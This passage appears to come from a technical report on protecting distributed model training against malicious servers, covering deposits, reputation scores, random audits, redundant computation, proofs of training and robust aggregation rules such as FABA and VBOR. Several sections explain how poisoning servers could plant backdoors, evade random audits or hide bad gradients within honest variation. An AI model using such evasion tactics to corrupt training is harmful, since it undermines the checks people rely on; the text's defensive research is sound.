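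Attestation can help here too, because each processor has its own identifier and the coordinator can allow only one place per processor. An attacker who wants twenty places then needs twenty processors, even after breaking the protection on all of them.

A deposit makes each identity cost money. Suppose a cheating server gains G if it escapes detection and loses its deposit D if the coordinator catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating loses money on average if p·D > (1 − p)·G, so the deposit must exceed G·(1 − p)/p. For a gain of $100, the deposit must exceed $100 if the coordinator catches half of all cheats, and $900 if it catches one in ten. Weak checking therefore requires deposits that many honest owners won't pay, especially if a faulty chip could cost them the money. A $900 deposit also won't deter an attacker who values a backdoor at $1 million.

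The coordinator can cap how many servers one owner places in the job, but only if it can tell owners apart, which requires verified identities. A cap per hosting company or block of network addresses is easier to enforce but less exact, because an attacker can rent machines from several hosts, and honest servers on the same mobile network may appear to share an address.

The coordinator can also look for false identities by comparing updates. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) describes an earlier defence, FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of participants whose updates resemble one another, since servers under common control tend to push the model in the same direction. This makes some sense when honest participants have different private data. When the coordinator hands out similar data, honest servers also send similar gradients, and FoolsGold could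 reduce their influence too.

### Reputation scores

A coordinator that admits unknown servers can give each server a reputation that rises or falls with its behavior, and weight the server's updates by that reputation. Sheikhi and colleagues propose Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, which combines the server's reputation with a check on its current update.

In each round, the coordinator finds the geometric median of the updates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then measures the distance Δ from each update to that point and turns it into a mark φ. With the researchers' standard thresholds of 3 and 7:

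- φ = 1 if Δ is 3 or less
- φ = (7 − Δ)/4 if Δ is between 3 and 7
- φ = 0 if Δ is 7 or more

The server's reputation r then changes according to

new r = ρ·r + (1 − ρ)·φ

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the reputation changes. The server's weight in the average is proportional to r·φ. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a server with a perfect reputation of 1 sends an update at distance 5. Its mark is 0.5, so the update counts about half as much as usual, and its reputation falls to 0.95. After ten rounds with a mark of zero, a perfect reputation would fall to 0.35.

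Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method with ten participants on two sets of network-traffic records, one from their own 5G test network and the other a public benchmark. The task was to distinguish network attacks from normal traffic. Some participants flipped labels, added noise or reversed their updates, and others imitated backdoor and Sybil attacks.

| Method | Accuracy on 5G data | Accuracy on public data |
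|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Bulyan, a stricter relative of Krum | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Median | 71.2% | 57.2% |
| Plain average | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 49.1% |

On the 5G data, the distance check alone gave 84.8%, and reputation alone gave 78.5%. According to the researchers, reputation alone reacts too slowly, so attackers do their damage in the early rounds, before their scores fall.

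These results are weaker evidence than they look. The model was a logistic regression with at most 30 parameters, far simpler than a neural network. The "Sybil" attack only added large changes to a participant's parameters. The "backdoor" added a fixed set of numbers, and the paper did not measure whether the model learned a hidden behaviour. The paper describes all its improvements on the 5G data as statistically significant, but by its own figures six of the nine comparisons are not.

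In the test of the method's separate parts, seven of the ten participants were malicious. A geometric median can't protect against a majority that sends the same false update, because the median moves to that update and the honest servers become the outliers. The method probably still worked because the attackers' updates pointed in different directions. It also depends on well-chosen thresholds. Raising the upper threshold from 7 to 20, which lets more distant updates through, cut accuracy from 98.7% to 72.6%.

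Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that a server could behave well to build trust and then attack selectively. Under their formula, this might lower its reputation only slightly. With ρ at 0.9, a server that sends an update at distance 5 every tenth round and behaves well in between keeps a reputation of at least 0.92. A server that keeps every false update within distance 3 loses no reputation.

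If newcomers start with full reputation, an expelled owner can escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name. Starting newcomers at zero makes a new name less useful, because they need 22 good rounds to reach a reputation of 0.9, but it also wastes much of an honest newcomer's early work.

### A worked decision: twenty servers from four owners

Suppose a coordinator needs servers for a job with assigned data and receives these offers:

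- A hosting company offers ten servers in a locked data centre, with attestation and ownership certificates.
- A university offers five servers in a locked machine room, with the same evidence.
- A chain of shops offers three servers in its back rooms, with attestation.
- An unnamed account offers two servers, with a deposit but no attestation.

The coordinator plans to use a robust rule, which needs an honest majority. It can't admit all twenty servers, because the hosting company alone would then have half. The table shows the effect of different caps, with the owners in the order above. The last column gives the number of other bad servers the job could tolerate if the largest owner turned hostile.

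| Cap per owner | Servers admitted | Total | Bad servers tolerated | Left to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 5, 3, 2 | 20 | 9 | Majority already lost |
| 9 | 9, 5, 3, 2 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 7, 5, 3, 2 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 3, 2 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

A cap of five is the best choice here. It excludes a quarter of the computing power offered, and a lower cap would exclude more without increasing the safety margin. The hosting company's other five servers can replace its admitted ones when they go offline.

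Suppose each named owner has a 10% chance of being hostile, the unnamed one has a 30% chance, and they act independently. Without a cap, the chance that hostile owners control at least half the servers is 10.3%. A cap of nine reduces it to 4.6%, and a cap of five to 2.8%. With a cap of five, hostile owners can control half the servers only if they include at least two of the three named owners, because the unnamed owner has only two servers.

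The two extra servers could still be used to plant a backdoor. Admitting them raises the chance of having at least one hostile owner in the job from 27% to 49%. If the model classifies birds, the coordinator might accept them with a starting reputation of zero and check their work often. If it approves payments, the coordinator should turn them away, because two more servers aren't worth that risk.

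Before settling on the list, the coordinator should ask who manages the shops' servers. If the hosting company manages them remotely, an attacker who breaks into the company could corrupt eight of the fifteen servers at once. The coordinator would then have to count the two owners as one when applying the cap.

No cap can protect this job against every pair of hostile owners, because any split of the four owners into two pairs leaves one pair with at least half the servers. Adding a fifth owner would help more than lowering the cap on the existing four. If another named operator offered three servers and the coordinator set the cap at three, the job would have fourteen servers and could tolerate any two hostile owners. The chance of losing the majority would fall to 1.8%.

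## Checking the servers' computations

Attestation can show which program a server loaded, but a server with a worn-out chip or an owner with a stolen signing key can still send a wrong gradient. The coordinator can also test the work itself by redoing a random sample, giving the same task to several servers, running a short calculation that a wrong answer would probably fail, or requiring a mathematical proof that the answer is correct.

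Nearly all these tests require the coordinator to know which examples a server used, so they suit data the coordinator assigns and rarely work with data the servers keep private. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that their method, which has several servers repeat each task, does not apply to federated learning. The main exception is the zero-knowledge proof, which can check computations on data the coordinator never sees but still requires a great deal of computation.

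### Random audits

After a server returns a gradient, the coordinator can audit it by recomputing the gradient from the same parameters and examples on a trusted machine. Auditing every gradient would mean repeating all the servers' work, so the coordinator has to choose which gradients to check.

Xia and colleagues prove that checking at predictable times doesn't work, assuming that attackers know the whole system, including the timetable. A bad server can then send correct gradients whenever an audit is due and arbitrary ones in the other rounds. The timing of audits must therefore be random, and the attackers must not learn of an audit before the server sends its gradient.

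Suppose the coordinator audits a server in a share q of rounds, and the server cheats in a share c of them. The server can't time its cheating to avoid the audits, so the chance of catching it in any one round is qc. Over k rounds:

chance of catching the server = 1 − (1 − qc)^k

With an audit rate of 2%, a server that always cheats has an 87% chance of being caught within 100 rounds. A server that cheats in a tenth of the rounds has only an 18% chance.

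A server that cheats less often takes longer to be caught, but on average it doesn't get more bad gradients through. Each bad gradient has a 2% chance of being audited whenever it arrives, so an average of 49 get through before the coordinator catches one. This takes about 50 rounds if the server always cheats and about 500 if it cheats in a tenth of them. A server that needs to send only five bad gradients has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

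The harm those gradients do depends on how the coordinator combines them. Under plain averaging, the first one can replace the whole model, and there is a 98% chance that nobody checks it. Limiting the size of each update makes audits much more useful. In the earlier ten-server example, one hostile server could lower the average only from 1.0 to 0.7 when updates were clipped. At that rate, 49 bad gradients reduce progress by about 15 honest rounds' worth. If the coordinator has kept the server's old gradients, it can also recompute them to find the first wrong one and return to a copy of the model from before it.

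Deposits don't help much against an attacker who needs only one bad gradient. If the chance of detecting that gradient is 2%, the earlier formula gives a required deposit of 49 times the attacker's gain, or $4,900 for a gain of $100.

Xia and colleagues object that random checks waste computation and slow training, but the waste is small at low audit rates. Auditing twenty servers at a rate of 2% means recomputing an average of 0.4 gradients per round, less than half of one server's work. With the same amount of recomputation, the coordinator can instead focus on the servers it trusts least, for example by auditing only the two servers from the unnamed account at a rate of 20%. If one of them cheats every round, the coordinator has an 89% chance of catching it within ten rounds.

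### Giving the same task to several servers

If two servers do the same task and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the coordinator can't tell which. With three servers it can take a majority vote, which works if no more than one is bad. Outvoting s bad servers that work together takes 2s + 1 copies of each task.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) builds a training method on this idea. In its simplest form, the coordinator withstands s bad servers by dividing the servers into groups of 2s + 1. Every server in a group computes gradients on the same examples and sends back their sum. The coordinator takes the majority answer from each group and adds these answers together. To withstand two bad servers among fifteen, it uses three groups of five. Each server then does five times as much work as it would without repetition, so fifteen servers make only as much progress as three.

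In return, the coordinator gets exactly the model it would have trained without an attack. This holds whatever the bad servers send, even if honest gradients on different examples don't resemble one another. The DRACO paper proves that no method can guarantee this with fewer than 2s + 1 copies. Up to s attackers can collude without changing the result, but three colluders in the same group of five would control its vote.

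Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) object in *AGGREGATHOR* that making workers repeat one another's calculations defeats the purpose of sharing them out. In the DRACO experiments, repeating calculations was several times to orders of magnitude faster than a defence based on the geometric median, which can take longer to compute than the gradients themselves. But Damaskinos and colleagues wrote more efficient versions of other robust rules and found them faster than DRACO.

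Konstantinidis and colleagues use fewer copies but accept that some gradients may be wrong. Their main scheme, Aspis, divides each batch of examples into one part for every possible set of r servers and gives each set its part. With seven servers and r = 3, there are 35 parts. Each server works on 15 of them, and each pair of servers shares five.

The coordinator then links each pair of servers that agree on all the parts they share. Honest servers always agree, so they are all linked to one another. If there is a single largest set of servers that are all linked to one another, the coordinator trusts that set and ignores the rest. Bad servers that act independently contradict the honest ones and so fall outside the set.

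Colluding servers can avoid detection by choosing which servers to contradict. Suppose servers 1, 2 and 3 are malicious. They send false results only on parts that they share with servers 4, 5 and 6, and always agree with server 7. Servers 1, 2, 3 and 7 then all agree with one another, but so do servers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The coordinator can't determine which set is honest, so it takes a majority vote on each part and then a median across the parts.

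This still limits the damage, because the colluders can safely falsify a part only if every server working on it is either a colluder or one of their chosen victims, and they have a majority on half of those parts. With s colluders and an odd r, they can corrupt at most ½·C(2s, r) parts. Three colluders among fifteen servers can corrupt 10 of the 455 parts when r is 3, or 2.2%. Without repetition, they would control 20% of the gradients. The table gives the corresponding figures for other numbers of colluders.

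| Colluders among fifteen servers | Copies DRACO needs | Gradients corrupted at worst, Aspis with three copies | Gradients corrupted without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 7% |
| 3 | 7 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 11 | 13% | 33% |
| 7 | 15 | 40% | 47% |

With seven colluders, DRACO has every server do the entire job, while three copies under Aspis are barely better than none.

Aspis also needs large batches, at least 455 examples per round for fifteen servers, and large batches can make a model learn less well. A variant called Aspis+ uses far fewer parts and shuffles the assignments every round, so a bad server soon contradicts many honest ones. In the researchers' tests, it found every bad server within about five rounds. Those bad servers were chosen at random and stayed the same for several rounds, so attackers who took turns might go undetected for longer.

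Both schemes treat the servers as unrelated, but a coordinator that knows who owns them can avoid much of the repeated computation. The fifteen-server job from the admission example had five servers from a hosting company, five from a university, three from a chain of shops and two from an unnamed account. The coordinator can form five groups of three, each with one hosting server, one university server and one from the shops or the unnamed account. No owner then has more than one vote in any group, so three copies are enough to withstand any single hostile owner, whereas DRACO would need eleven to withstand any five bad servers. The hosting company and the university could still control every group by working together. If the hosting company also manages the shops' servers, it controls three of the five groups by itself.

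Two copies can be enough if the coordinator can settle disagreements with little computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each server keep fingerprints of its intermediate results. When two servers disagree, a referee, who may be the coordinator, compares their fingerprints and finds the first operation where they differ. The servers had the same inputs up to that point, so the referee needs to recompute only that operation to see which server is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the servers took many training steps before reporting, the referee first finds the step where they diverged, and the servers rerun a small part of the training, under 6% in one set-up.

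The method gives the right answer if at least one of the two servers is honest. If both collude and send the same false answer, the coordinator sees no dispute and accepts it, so the servers should have different owners.

### Why honest servers can disagree

Comparing answers is simple only if honest servers produce exactly the same numbers, and servers with different kinds of chip often don't. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

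Real chips keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums. A GPU splits each long sum among many parallel threads, in an order that depends on its design. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of differences between chips. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

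*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced three different models, even with the same software version, the same random seed and settings meant to make the results repeatable. Edge servers may vary much more than three types of GPU from one manufacturer.

The simplest remedy is a tolerance, where the coordinator treats two gradients as equal if the distance between them is less than 1% of their length, after checking that gradients from healthy chips differ by less than that. This would catch the worst gradient error in the cloud platform's tests of faulty machines (5.1%) but miss smaller faults. It would also let an attacker add an error of just under 1% in the same direction every round. Such errors can add up over time, unlike ordinary rounding errors,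 which vary in direction and largely cancel out.

Small differences also grow during training, so a coordinator that compares models after many steps needs a wider tolerance than one that compares single gradients. Srivastava and colleagues cite several successful attacks on proof of learning, an earlier method that accepted small differences between saved models.

Their own method removes the differences. Both machines calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which usually gives the same result. The results still differ when two nearly equal numbers fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as when 2.499 becomes 2 and 2.501 becomes 3. The server therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, the three GPU types produced identical models of up to 117 million parameters.

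Another approach is to make every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library for this, which made training a language model of about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower on one type of GPU. Donaghy and colleagues used the same library to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and get the same result, down to the last bit. The software has to match the least capable chip, so it makes every chip replace extremely small numbers with zero, as Apple's do.

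OPEN-1B's training cost about five times as much as training with well-optimised standard software. The standard software used fast low-precision arithmetic, which probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the earlier 60%. If a coordinator trained a model the way OPEN-1B was trained and had two servers do every task, the total cost would be about ten times that of ordinary training.

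A less demanding option is to give each repeated task to servers with the same chip and software. Their results should match exactly if the software fixes the order of its calculations. But this makes it harder to include servers from different owners in every group, because the hosting company and the university may not have bought the same hardware.

### Cheap tests for matrix products

Repeating a whole task to check it is wasteful if a short calculation can reveal a wrong answer. Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking the product of two matrices takes far less work than computing it.

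The best-known method is Freivalds' check. Suppose a server has to multiply the matrices A and B, and it returns a matrix C. The coordinator picks a random vector v, computes A(Bv), and compares the result with Cv. If C is correct, the two vectors are the same.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50. If the coordinator picks v = (0, 1):

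- B times v is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50)
- C times v is (22, 51)

The vectors differ, so the coordinator knows that the answer is wrong. With v = (1, 0), both calculations would give (19, 43) and the coordinator would miss the error. If the coordinator fills v with random zeros and ones, each check detects a wrong product at least half the time. Ten checks, each with a new random v, miss fewer than one wrong product in a thousand.

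The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, while one check takes 300 million. As with audits, the server must not know v before it answers. Rounding is also a problem, because ordinary decimal arithmetic can make the two vectors differ slightly even when C is right. Many schemes avoid this by converting the data to whole numbers and using modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

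*Secure Coded Cooperative Computation at the Heterogeneous Edge against Byzantine Attacks* (Keshtkarjahromi, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) presents a related test for edge devices. In its system, SC3, one device shares the work of multiplying a matrix by a vector with nearby devices over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It mixes the rows of the matrix so that it doesn't need every answer. In a simple version, one worker receives the top half of the matrix, another the bottom half, and a third the sum of the two halves. Any two correct answers are enough to work out the full result, so the device can do without one that is late or wrong.

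To find wrong answers, SC3 uses a homomorphic hash. This is a fingerprint that lets the device calculate what the fingerprint of the right answer should be without working out the answer. The hash of a number a is

h(a) = g^(a mod p) mod m

where p and m are prime numbers and g is a suitably chosen base. Adding numbers corresponds to multiplying their hashes, because g^a × g^b = g^(a+b).

As an example, let p = 11, m = 23 and g = 4, which are far too small for real use. A worker has to multiply the row (2, 3) by the vector (1, 2), and the right answer is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The device already has the hashes of the vector's entries, h(1) = 4 and h(2) = 16. It combines them as 4² × 16³, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The hash of 8 is also 9, so a correct answer passes. If the worker returns 7, its hash is 8 and the check fails. An answer of 19 would pass, because 19 and 8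 leave the same remainder when divided by 11. With large primes, such accidents are very unlikely.

Checking each answer separately would be slow, so SC3 combines many answers from one worker and checks them together. Its light check gives each answer a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. Equal and opposite errors are the hardest to find. If a worker adds 5 to one answer and subtracts 5 from another, the errors cancel whenever the two answers get the same sign, which happens half the time. Keshtkarjahromi and colleagues prove that the light check catches at least 50% of attacks of any kind. Their heavy check multiplies each answer by a random number from a much larger range and catches a fraction 1 − 1/p of attacks. It takes more computation than the light check but less than redoing the multiplication.

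*Decode-and-Compare* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also mixes the rows of the matrix, so that answers from any k servers are enough to work out the result, but it doesn't use hashes. The user computes the result from different groups of k servers and accepts it when two groups agree. If a fifth of the servers are bad, this takes 2.5 times the basic amount of computation when every server does the whole task (k = 1), but only about 1.6 times when k is 4. The scheme assumes that bad servers don't collude, which is a serious weakness if one owner runs several of them, because two colluders can be enough to make two groups agree on a false result.

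The most recent edge scheme, *FVCC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), combines a faster way of mixing and recovering the data with a test based on Freivalds' check. It recovers results about twice as fast as the best earlier scheme and reduces training time by 38.55% on small tasks and 42.87% on large ones, without lowering the model's accuracy. These reductions are relative to other defences, so FVCC may still be slower than unprotected training. They also include the time saved by faster recovery, so they don't show how much time the test itself takes.

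All these methods check matrix products, but a neural network also applies other operations between those products, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. To check a whole gradient, the coordinator would therefore need the intermediate results and would have to test the products one by one. For a large model, sending those results over an edge connection could take longer than the computation.

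### Proofs of training

A server can also keep records that let others check its training later. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a certificate that shows how someone trained a model and on what data. At every update, their software records fingerprints of the data and the model before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change or remove a step without being detected. It also reruns a random sample of updates, about 1% in the experiments, to confirm that they follow the declared training method.

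A valid certificate is strong evidence that the model was trained on the declared data with no undeclared updates. It can also show whether a particular example was in the training data. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, certification made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

Sampling 1% of updates works well against cheating that affects much of a run. By the audit formula, it has a 99% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 500 updates, but only a 63% chance of catching one who falsifies 100. The fingerprints make it harder to hide a change in a single update, because a change that leaves the fingerprints the same has to affect many parameters at once.

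In the practical version of the certificate, a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This assumption is the weak point for edge servers, because a stranger who owns the server has plenty of time to try. The method also certifies a complete training run, so it suits a server that trains on its own for many steps better than one that sends a gradient every round.

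A zero-knowledge proof lets a server prove that it carried out a given calculation correctly without revealing the data, and it doesn't rely on a trusted program or chip. The server first publishes fingerprints of its data and parameters, so it can't change them later. It then proves that its update follows from them.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work. The server rewrites its calculation as a long list of equations in modular arithmetic. It commits to every intermediate value and then answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. As in Freivalds' check, a few random tests replace a complete recalculation. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the proof uses a table of allowed inputs and outputs.

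Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. The server has to process every intermediate value using numbers up to about 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. One training step for a model with 7 billion parameters involves 2.9 terabytes of data. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can handle this only because the software processes one layer at a time.

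The technology has improved quickly. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier. By November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reported two to four minutes per step for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on one data-centre GPU. The language-model figures are for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

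*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step but doesn't give the size of the model, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

Producing a proof for one training step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step. For 10,000 steps, the training would take 20 to 40 minutes and the proofs would take two to four weeks. Few edge servers have a GPU that could produce the proofs at all.

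Proving only some of the training steps reduces the computation required. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that produce proofs for a random sample of steps. Proving a 1% sample, or 10,000 steps, would take three to seven hours. The server must commit to every step before it learns which ones it has to prove. A server that falsifies only a few steps will probably still escape detection.

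In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer proves how well the finished model does on test examples, rather than proving the training steps. The trainer first commits to the model, and an auditor then chooses the examples. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. The proof is useful to an outsider who isn't allowed to see the model, but adds little for a coordinator that holds the model and can run the tests itself. It would reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's examples triggered it.

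Even a complete proof of every step covers only the calculation. It can't expose false labels in a server's private data.

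## Combining gradients so that a minority cannot steer the model

Audits and repeated tasks let some wrong gradients through, and almost none of these checks work when servers keep their data private. The coordinator therefore also needs to combine gradients so that a few bad ones can't spoil the result. Robust aggregation rules do this by replacing the plain average in each round of training. Most of them use only the gradients that arrive, so they need no special hardware or access to a server's data, but they do need a majority of the servers to be honest.

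### How the main rules work

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the values that the servers sent for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of servers is even.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The coordinator assumes at most b servers are bad, throws away the b largest and b smallest values, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) studied both rules, with the aim of losing only the accuracy that any defence against Byzantine servers must lose.

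The geometric median, which Hybrid Reputation Aggregation also uses, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Every gradient pulls on the result equally hard, however far away it is, so a server gains little by sending an enormous one. No formula gives this point directly, so the coordinator starts with a guess and improves it step by step, which is slow. In 2017, Chen and colleagues proved that training with a version of this rule can succeed when just under half the servers are bad, even if different servers fail in each round.

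Krum selects the gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. The coordinator adds up the squared distances from each of the n gradients to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses only the gradient with the smallest total. Xia and colleagues object that this wastes most of the honest servers' work and makes training hardly better than on one machine. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring gradients. Practitioners often prefer it, but nobody had proved it robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

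Xia and colleagues proposed two rules that keep more of the gradients. In FABA, the coordinator averages all the gradients, deletes the one farthest from the average, and repeats this with the rest until it has deleted b gradients. It then uses the average of those that remain. In VBOR, the coordinator computes the average and standard deviation once, then averages only the gradients within one standard deviation of the average. VBOR doesn't require a guess at the number of bad servers.

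### An example with eight servers

Suppose six honest servers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and two bad servers send −10 and −8. The average of the honest gradients is 1.0, but the average of all eight is −1.5.

With b set to 2, FABA first deletes −10, which is 8.5 away from the average. The average of the remaining seven values is −0.29, so it deletes −8 next because that is now the farthest away. The six honest values remain, and their average is 1.0. The standard deviation of all eight values is 4.36, so under VBOR the coordinator keeps everything between −5.86 and 2.86, which also leaves exactly the honest values.

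Suppose the bad servers both send 0.85 instead. The average of all eight values is 0.9625, and the 1.1 from an honest server is farthest from it, so FABA deletes that first. It then deletes one of the 0.85s. The other 0.85 stays in, and the average of the remaining six values is 0.958.

| Rule | Bad servers send −10 and −8 | Bad servers send 0.85 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.5 | 0.963 |
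| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FABA, two deletions | 1.0 | 0.958 |
| VBOR | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median, so it also gives 1.0 in both cases. The median and Krum look best here partly because four honest servers happened to send exactly 1.0. Against the 0.85s, FABA does slightly worse than no defence.

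The FABA procedure printed in Xia and colleagues' paper stops one deletion earlier than their proof requires, so anyone implementing it should check the number of deletions. In the first case above, the printed procedure would remove only −10 and return −0.29.

VBOR has a more serious weakness. One bad server can stretch the standard deviation so far that another passes the test. If the bad servers send −8,000 and −1,000, the average is about −1,124 and the standard deviation about 2,619. The coordinator throws out −8,000 but keeps −1,000, and the result is −142. Larger numbers do more damage. The paper's proof for several bad servers assumes that all their gradients pass the test, so it doesn't cover this attack. FABA recomputes the average after each deletion, so it removes both values and returns 1.0.

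### Attacks that hide within honest variation

The servers that sent 0.85 differed only slightly from an honest server that sent 0.9. A competent attacker aims for a difference this small. It estimates the average and spread of the honest gradients, for instance from those its own servers compute, and then has all its servers send a value slightly to one side of that average.

The harm in a single round is small, since a result of 0.958 instead of 1.0 slows progress on that parameter by about 4%. But honest gradients usually shrink as a model improves, while the scatter from random batches remains. If every value in the second case were 0.98 lower, the honest average would be only 0.02 and the bad servers would send −0.13. FABA would then return −0.022, moving the parameter in the wrong direction.

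Small changes that move the model in the same direction add up over many rounds, even though no single round looks suspicious. Errors kept just inside a rounding tolerance add up in the same way.

One remedy is to reduce the scatter that the attacker hides in. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, have each server send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

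new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × new gradient

If the random errors in different rounds are independent, a momentum coefficient μ of 0.9 reduces the scatter to about 23% of its original size, and 0.99 reduces it to about 7%. The attacker then has to stay much closer to the honest average to go unnoticed. Momentum can't remove differences that last from round to round, such as those between servers with different data.

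### How far a hidden gradient can push the result

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm a hidden gradient can do under FABA. Let ε be the greatest distance between any honest gradient and the honest average, and let l be the distance between the honest average and the average of the bad gradients. If a share α of the gradients is bad, the average of all the gradients lies on the line between those two averages, αl from the honest one and (1 − α)l from the bad one.

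Every honest gradient is therefore within αl + ε of the overall average, and at least one bad gradient is at least (1 − α)l away from it. FABA is certain to delete a bad gradient if

(1 − α)l > αl + ε, or equivalently l > ε/(1 − 2α)

If l is smaller than this, FABA may delete an honest gradient, but only if no bad gradient is farther from the overall average. Every bad gradient must then also be within αl + ε of the overall average. Since the overall average is αl from the honest average, every bad gradient is within 2αl + ε of the honest average. This distance is at most ε/(1 − 2α), because l is at most ε/(1 − 2α).

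After αn deletions, FABA has either removed all the bad gradients or kept only gradients within ε/(1 − 2α) of the honest average. The average of the gradients it keeps must also lie within that distance.

The limit is 1.33ε when 12.5% of the servers are bad, 2ε at 25%, 5ε at 40% and 10ε at 45%. At 50%, the formula's denominator is zero, so it gives no guarantee.

In the example, ε is 0.1 and a quarter of the servers are bad, so no gradient that FABA keeps can be more than 0.2 from the honest average. If both bad servers send 0.79, FABA deletes both values. If they send 0.81, FABA keeps one, but its result is still 0.952 because the other five values it keeps are honest.

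The guarantee is weaker for large models because ε grows with the number of parameters. If each of a million entries typically differs from its average by 0.1, an honest gradient is about 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100 away from the honest average. A bad server can therefore change a single entry by 100 and still be no farther from the average than an honest server. Xia and colleagues criticise Krum's assumptions for depending on the number of parameters, but their own ε depends on it as well. The median and trimmed mean would catch this particular attack because they are computed separately for each entry.

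### The 2020 experiments and their running times

Xia and colleagues tested FABA and VBOR on four graphics cards in one laboratory. They simulated eight workers, two of them bad, and then 32 workers, nine of them bad. The models were small image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The bad workers made the three simple errors described earlier: random noise, wrong labels and a single altered number.

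With both rules, the model learned almost as well as it did without an attack, and faster than with Krum or the geometric median. Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 98.2% and 99.2% with one, two or three bad workers out of eight (at most 37.5%).

These results show that the rules can handle crude errors. Xia and colleagues assume that attackers know the whole system, and say that any outlier removal could easily filter out attackers who don't. But the three attacks they test don't use this knowledge. None of the attacks keeps its wrong gradients within the variation among honest ones, and none uses one bad worker as a decoy for another.

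The comparison of running times remains useful. The table averages the times over the three attacks.

| Rule | MNIST, 32 workers | CIFAR-10, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 397 minutes | 177 minutes |
| Krum | 196 minutes | 104 minutes |
| FABA | 68 minutes | 92 minutes |
| VBOR | 55 minutes | 92 minutes |

The paper gives FABA's running time as O(n), or proportional to the number of servers, in one place and as O(n²) in another. O(n²) is correct if the corrupted share stays the same as servers are added, because FABA measures the distance to every remaining gradient before each deletion, and the number of deletions also grows. With 1,000 servers, a quarter of them corrupted, FABA measures about 219,000 distances per round, compared with about 500,000 for Krum and 1,000 for VBOR. Each distance calculation uses every parameter in the model.

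With eight workers, Krum, FABA and VBOR took similar times, and only the geometric median was much slower. But edge jobs may have hundreds or thousands of workers, and the coordinator has to apply the rule in every round, so Xia and colleagues proposed VBOR despite its lower accuracy. VBOR is weak against decoys, which makes it a poor choice if two bad servers might cooperate.

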